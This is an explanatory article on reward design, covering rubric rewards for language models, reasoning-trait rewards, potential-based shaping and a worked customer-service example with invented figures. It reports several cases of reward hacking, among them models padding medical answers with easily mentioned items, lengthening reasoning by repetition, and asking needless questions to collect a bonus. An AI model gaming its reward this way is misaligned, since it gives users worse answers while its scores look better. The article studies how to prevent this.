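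The researchers also tested the medical reward by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Under a weighted sum, a model that cannot reliably make the right medical decision can recover the lost points by adding items that are easy to mention.

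They then changed one part of the training at a time to rule out other explanations:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical items given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, weak KL penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
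| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The shorter length limit made answers 42 percent shorter without making them much more appropriate, so length alone was not the problem. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

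Grouping criteria, so that the model gets credit only if its answer meets every criterion in the group, helped more. Suppose an answer has a 10 percent chance of giving the right referral and a 20 percent chance of mentioning fluids, and the two criteria are independent and equally weighted. If the model learns to mention fluids 90 percent of the time, its expected reward rises from 0.15 to 0.50 under a weighted sum, but only from 0.02 to 0.09 if the two criteria form a group. The proposed method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

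Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38 percent. The weighted sum is therefore part of the cause, but most of the loss remained. Another experiment in the paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation about equally well. It added a single criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding this criterion to the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, and adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, but the result shows that the original list left out something important.

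The measured fall in appropriateness depends on which judge is used. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but only 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another.

Copying good answers worked better than any of the rewards, at least in medicine. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate whole answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. The model could not earn extra reward by meeting more of the rubric's criteria than these answers did. However, its scores fell by 5.7 points on a medical exam and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond.

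### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric has to be most accurate about the best answers. In the KL-penalty formula behind IR³, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1. After training, 63 percent of the model's answers come from the original top tenth by reward and under 1 percent come from the original bottom half, so mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter.

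One method takes the two answers that score highest on the current rubric, uses a language model to identify how they differ, and adds that difference to the rubric as a new criterion. In one medical case where two strong answers had tied, the new criterion required an answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

Repeatedly refining the rubric with varied, excellent answers raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model on medical questions from 21.7 to 34.4 percent, and its HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. Refining it with one pair of merely good answers left the results almost unchanged, at 22.4 percent and 0.291. The refined rubrics picked the better of two strong answers 47.9 percent of the time, up from 40.3 percent. Both figures are below half partly because ties counted as errors.

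The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which probably inflates the method's results, although HealthBench is a more independent check. The theory also assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward, which is false if a rubric favours the longer of the two. In longer training runs, quality still fell eventually, but much later than with the original rubrics.

### Changing the rubric at every step

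In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly remove 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each training step. They score all the answers to a given prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. This is meant to keep a trick for satisfying one criterion from being rewarded every time.

On average, dropout does not change which answer is ahead. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, and an answer beats its group's average by δₖ on criterion k, then its lead has

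mean = (1 − f) · Σ wₖδₖ

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it is why the method works.

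A stronger judge measured quality on questions unlike those used in training. For the largest model, 50 percent dropout raised the average late-training score from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. In medicine, 60 percent dropout did slightly worse than no dropout. A method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers also did worse.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and then fell 21.5 points, while with dropout it peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4. Because the peaks were close, a designer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have had a much better model than one who used dropout and kept going. Finding the peak requires an occasional check by a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the training judge in these experiments.

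Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes the requirement only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

### Paying only for what the answer contains

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and removed the content the criterion required. One judge still credited 82.0 percent of the criteria it had originally credited, and a newer one credited 69.8 percent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives credit.

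In this method, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. The method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing.

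On PubMedQA, a test with known answers about medical research, the method beat a standard training algorithm by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The best of three simpler培training algorithms, which left the rubric unchanged, achieved most of that gain and trailed the method by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Fan and Yoon trained each model only once. Removing the evidence checks while keeping the rest of the method lowered scores by 1.2 points on a hard subset of HealthBench and 2.6 on a dental imaging test, so the checks seem to help somewhat.

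### Do failed steps make reasoning worse?

Designers can also look for traits of successful reasoning in the steps that many language models write out before they answer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, examined ten models on maths and science questions. They measured the length of the reasoning, the share of it spent reviewing earlier steps, and the share of steps in branches that the model later abandoned. Longer reasoning and more review both tended to accompany lower accuracy, but the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than either.

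Part of any such correlation could come from difficulty, since hard questions produce long reasoning, false starts and wrong answers. Feng and colleagues therefore had each model answer the same question several times and used each trait in turn to pick an answer. Picking the answer with the fewest failed steps improved accuracy the most. This holds the question constant but still only selects reasoning that happens to have the trait. A model that finds the right approach immediately will have few failed steps and a correct answer, even if failed steps do no harm.

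The experimenters then edited failed branches out of the reasoning, and accuracy improved significantly. Because this intervention changed neither the model's ability nor the difficulty of the question, neither can explain the improvement. The result suggests that a failed attempt left in the text misleads the model in later steps.

The experiment does not show that training a model to have fewer failed steps would help. The edit removes a failed step after the model has flagged it, whereas a reward would change whether the model flags failed steps at all. Suppose a model's first approach works 60 percent of the time. When it fails, the model detects the failure and tries another approach, which works half the time, so the model is right 80 percent of the time overall. A model rewarded for having no failed steps could stick with its first approach. Its share of failed steps would then fall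 to zero, but its accuracy would drop from 80 to 60 percent.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' reasoning with that of people thinking aloud. People used more abstraction and kept track of their own thinking more, while models tended to work through a problem in a fixed sequence. On loosely defined problems, the models underused the habits that correlated with success. Prompts that laid out a successful reasoning structure improved performance on complex problems, sometimes by a large margin. This is better evidence than the correlation, but training with a reward keeps pushing a model to use a habit more, unlike a single prompt.

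Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) directly rewarded a trait of reasoning in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Their reward depended on both correctness and length. A correct answer always earned more than a wrong one, but among wrong answers, longer reasoning lost fewer points, to encourage the model to keep trying on hard problems. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The researchers reduced the repetition by penalizing it.

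## How can a trait guide training without becoming the goal?

A penalty for diverging from a base policy limits how far a learner can pursue a trait. A designer can also change how the reward function credits the trait, so that pursuing it brings no lasting gain.

A program rewarded for progress towards a goal can learn to collect that reward without reaching the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the program earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

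Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of positions. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back add up to a gain of 1 point, so the bicycle can gain more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. If the designer also takes away 3 points for every step back, the two steps add up to a loss of 2 points, as they did without the bonus.

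### Taking the reward back

The paper behind those slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turns this repair into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in states that look more promising. When the learner moves from state s to state s', it receives the outcome reward plus

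F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose Φ is 1 in a good position and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. A learner given 1 point each time it enters a good position could collect points forever by leaving and returning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football program that is rewarded for touching the ball and so might touch it again and again. Under the potential form, the learner gains 1 point on entering the position and loses 1 on leaving, so it gains nothing by repeating the loop.

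The proof adds up the extra reward over a whole run, from state s₀ to state s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer makes the last term zero by setting Φ to zero in every final state. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

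This is true even if the trait is a bad one. In the invented chess example, the designer awarded 5 points for giving up the queen. If the trait were used as a potential instead, Φ would be 5 once the queen was gone. With γ = 1, the learner would gain 5 points when it gave up its queen and lose them when the game ended. It might waste many games on sacrifices, but a sacrifice that lost the game would never score better overall than a win.

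Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that loops can earn a little when γ is below 1. Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.99. A learner that stands still at the start earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 over an endless run. A learner that goes to the goal also gets a total of 1 from the shaping, plus the reward for arriving.

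### Is every other bonus unsafe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change of this kind except rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Suppose γ = 1 and two routes join the same two positions, with a bonus that totals 3 points along one and 1 point along the other. If the route with the smaller bonus is better by 1 point under the original reward, the learner will take the worse route.

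A bonus that doesn't take the potential form can still be safe. For example, a designer who knows that only one route exists can safely put a bonus on it. As Bahrpeyma explains, the potential form is the only one guaranteed to be safe in every environment, and researchers have found other safe forms by adding conditions. One of these forms subtracts every bonus by the end of the run.

### What the guarantee requires

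The learner must also have an outcome reward. Without one, every policy gets the same total, and there is nothing to learn. This rules the method out for many of the rubrics that developers use with language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state in that setting as the prompt plus the text so far, with γ usually 1 and the reward usually given at the end. A potential could count the criteria the text has met so far, but it would have to return to zero when the answer ended, so an answer that met ten criteria would earn no more than one that met two. A maths problem would still have the reward for a correct answer, but the question about a baby's fever would have no reward left.

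The trait must also be a feature of the state. "Has made three passes in this move" qualifies if the state includes a running count of passes. The potential can change during training, as long as each step uses the old state's potential when the learner left it and the new state's potential when the learner reached it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential during training.

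To keep the guarantee, the designer must set the potential to zero when a task ends. Otherwise, a chess player without a queen would keep the 5 points after the game, which is more than the 1 point for winning. Some designers deliberately leave the potential in place because, when only reaching the goal earns a reward, a zero potential at the end gives every run that misses the goal the same total, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore gives up the guarantee in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

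### Safe does not mean fast

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, in simple settings, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each state is. The trait therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct, and a good guess shortens training. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for training.

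Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the guess matters. Their program had to cross a small grid, seeing only the squares near it. A wall or a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way, and stepping into lava ended the run. They compared no extra reward with potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal and on the shortest walkable path. A fourth version paid for getting closer in a straight line but charged nothing for moving away, like the bicycle's reward. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, with ten runs in each cell:

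| | No extra reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 view | 56% | 45% | 84% | 0% |
| Lava, 5×5 view | 44% | 45% | 79% | not tested |
| Wall, 7×7 view | 89% | 90% | 88% | 0% |
| Wall, 5×5 view | 94% | 82% | 65% | not tested |

None of the 20 programs with the one-sided bonus learned the task. They went round in loops, although the bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential.

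The shortest-path potential helped a lot with lava, where the program mainly struggled to find the gap. But with a wall and the smaller view, three of the ten runs that used it never learned, while all ten runs without extra reward did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still was to blame, so they shifted the potential to penalize standing still. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

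Shaping also made the program die more often early in training. With the larger view, 53 percent of early runs ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23 percent when there was no extra reward. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of a run, where it had to be zero, so stepping into lava gave the same shaping reward as covering all the remaining distance at once. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5, while the best ordinary step earned about 0.12. Dying is never the best policy, because a run that reaches the goal gets the same total from shaping plus the real reward, but the program had to learn this from runs that ended in lava. For a robot or a hospital, mistakes during training may matter as much as the final policy.

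### Using demonstrations as hints

Expert behaviour can supply the potential. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, made it high when the learner did what a demonstrator had done in a similar state:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−‖s − s_d‖²/2σ)

The maximum runs over all demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took the same action a, and σ sets how far from each example the potential extends. The potential is 1 at a demonstrated state and falls towards 0 with distance from it.

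This approach needed far fewer examples than plain imitation to learn a nearly optimal policy for balancing a pole on a cart. In Super Mario, a single run by a mediocre player was enough to speed up learning. But imitation did better with the longest pole-balancing demonstrations. Five percent of the demonstrator's moves were random, and imitation averaged them out, while the potential nudged the learner toward each one.

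This potential depends on the action as well as the state, which weakens the guarantee. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti, 2020) explains that the learner must add the potential back to its estimates when it chooses an action, or it may prefer the wrong one. *D-Shape* (2022) avoids this problem by using only the states from a demonstration as targets, with a potential that rises as the learner gets closer to them.

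*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video to estimate how much of a task a robot or person had completed, and used its estimate as a potential. After adapting the model to a new task with one demonstration, the team raised a real robot's success rate from nearly zero to 95 percent in about 150 attempts, which took roughly an hour. Such a model can give high scores to situations its training videos never covered, so the paper also proposes comparing two estimates, one measured from the start of the task and one from the goal. When the two disagree strongly, the system mostly ignores the new reading.

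### Checking rewards that a language model wrote

Language models can now write reward functions as code, usually without the potential form. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a bonus at every step can encourage a learner to delay finishing, and even a one-time bonus may change which run the learner prefers.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats each such reward as a hypothesis to test. It pauses training, makes identical copies of the learner, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and scores all of them on the same measure of the outcome. Because the copies start out identical, earlier experience cannot explain differences in their scores.

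The rankings were unreliable while the learner was weak, probably because it had not yet reached the situations where the rewards differ. On a simulated robot-arm task, early tests were unstable or favoured a reward for rough signs of progress, and later ones favoured a reward closer to the task itself. Wu and colleagues then tried using the progress reward for a short warm-up before switching. These are average success scores over eight runs:

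| | Best score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra computing time | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, with a potential to smooth the switch | 0.314 | 0.036 |

Extra computing time explains much of the difference in best scores, but not the difference in final scores. Results varied a lot between runs, and no schedule was best for every set of rewards. Every method failed on another task, so that task provides no basis for ranking them.

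### Testing a trait before paying for it

Many designers will want to pay for a trait directly, because it does not fit the potential form or because they want a stronger push. They can find most of the likely faults in five steps:

| Step | Fault it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Include failures | The trait is just as common among those who failed | Finding records of failures |
| Vary the trait at random | The trait only accompanies success, or helps only in small amounts | A trial in which some cases go worse |
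| Train with and without the term | The learner would do as well without it | At least twice the training |
| Track the outcome as the trait score rises | The learner overdoes or fakes the trait | Repeated measurement of the outcome |
| Fade the term out | The trait still competes with the outcome | Tuning the speed, and more training |

Suppose a company is training a program to answer customers' questions. Its best human agents often ask a clarifying question first, so it considers paying the program for doing the same. The outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved, which the company judges by whether they write again within a week. (All the figures are invented.)

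In the company's 10,000 recorded conversations, agents asked a clarifying question in 64 percent of the successful ones and 53 percent of the failures. They solved 70 percent of problems when they asked and 60 percent when they did not. The trait passes this step, though it looks less impressive than it did among the best agents.

The company then has the untrained program ask a randomly chosen number of questions, with 2,000 conversations in each group:

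| Questions asked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 63% | 66% | 67% | 64% | 58% |

Asking one question adds 3 points instead of 10, and 3 points is only about two standard errors above zero. Most of the original gap probably arose because careful agents ask more questions. Asking four questions does harm, so the company decides to reward at most two.

Next it trains five copies of the program on the outcome plus the bonus, and five on the outcome alone. It measures all of them at regular intervals:

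| Stage of training | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid questions per conversation, with bonus | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Problems solved, with bonus | 65% | 71% | 75% | 73% | 68% |
| Problems solved, without bonus | 65% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 72% |

If results vary between copies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The bonus clearly helps at stage 2 but hurts by stage 4. A company that checked results only at the end would reject a useful bonus, and one that checked only the trait score would think training was steadily improving. In the stage 3 transcripts, the program asks for details the customer has already given. The random trial could not have caught this, because needless questions earned the program no reward until the company added the bonus.

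The company goes back to the copies from stage 2 and gradually reduces the bonus to zero. The programs settle at 1.3 questions per conversation and solve 77 percent of problems. Evidently, they still ask some useful questions without the bonus. If the success rate had fallen back to 72 percent, the bonus would have saved some time at most.

Choosing the best of several stages also selects partly for luck, just as studying the top few firms does. The company should therefore repeat the chosen schedule with new copies and measure them on new conversations. Wu and colleagues similarly chose a schedule on some runs and tested it on others. Khabibullaev and Dandekar fixed their main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs began, which makes it harder to pick a measure afterwards that makes the results look good.

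Reading old records first saves money because it costs much less than training ten programs. A company testing a bonus on its sales staff has to be more cautious, because it cannot return people to an earlier state as it could a program. It could try the bonus in a few randomly chosen branches and keep checking the outcome there.

### Measuring a trait without rewarding it

A designer who cannot run these tests can still measure the trait to detect problems, while leaving it out of the reward. A trait does not have to cause success to be useful this way. If a surgeon who normally works quickly becomes slow, a supervisor has a reason to find out why, even if ordering the surgeon to hurry would not help.

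Khabibullaev and Dandekar used several unrewarded traits like this. Before they tried shaping on the lava task, they recorded how their program failed. It rarely died after the earliest part of training. Most failed runs ran out of time, and in 88 percent of those the program never crossed the lava. This suggested that it needed help finding the gap more than a stronger warning about lava. The shortest-path potential helped, but an extra term that lowered the potential next to lava made no detectable difference.

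The learner has no direct incentive to fake an unrewarded trait, but the designer can accidentally restore that incentive. If a company trains 50 versions of a program and keeps the one with the best diagnostic score, it is selecting on the trait. If it adjusts the training until the score looks right, it is optimising the trait by hand. Staff may also work towards a figure they think their manager cares about, even if it does not affect their pay. A diagnostic is more trustworthy when someone examines the cases behind a poor score and the company chooses which version to keep by its outcomes.
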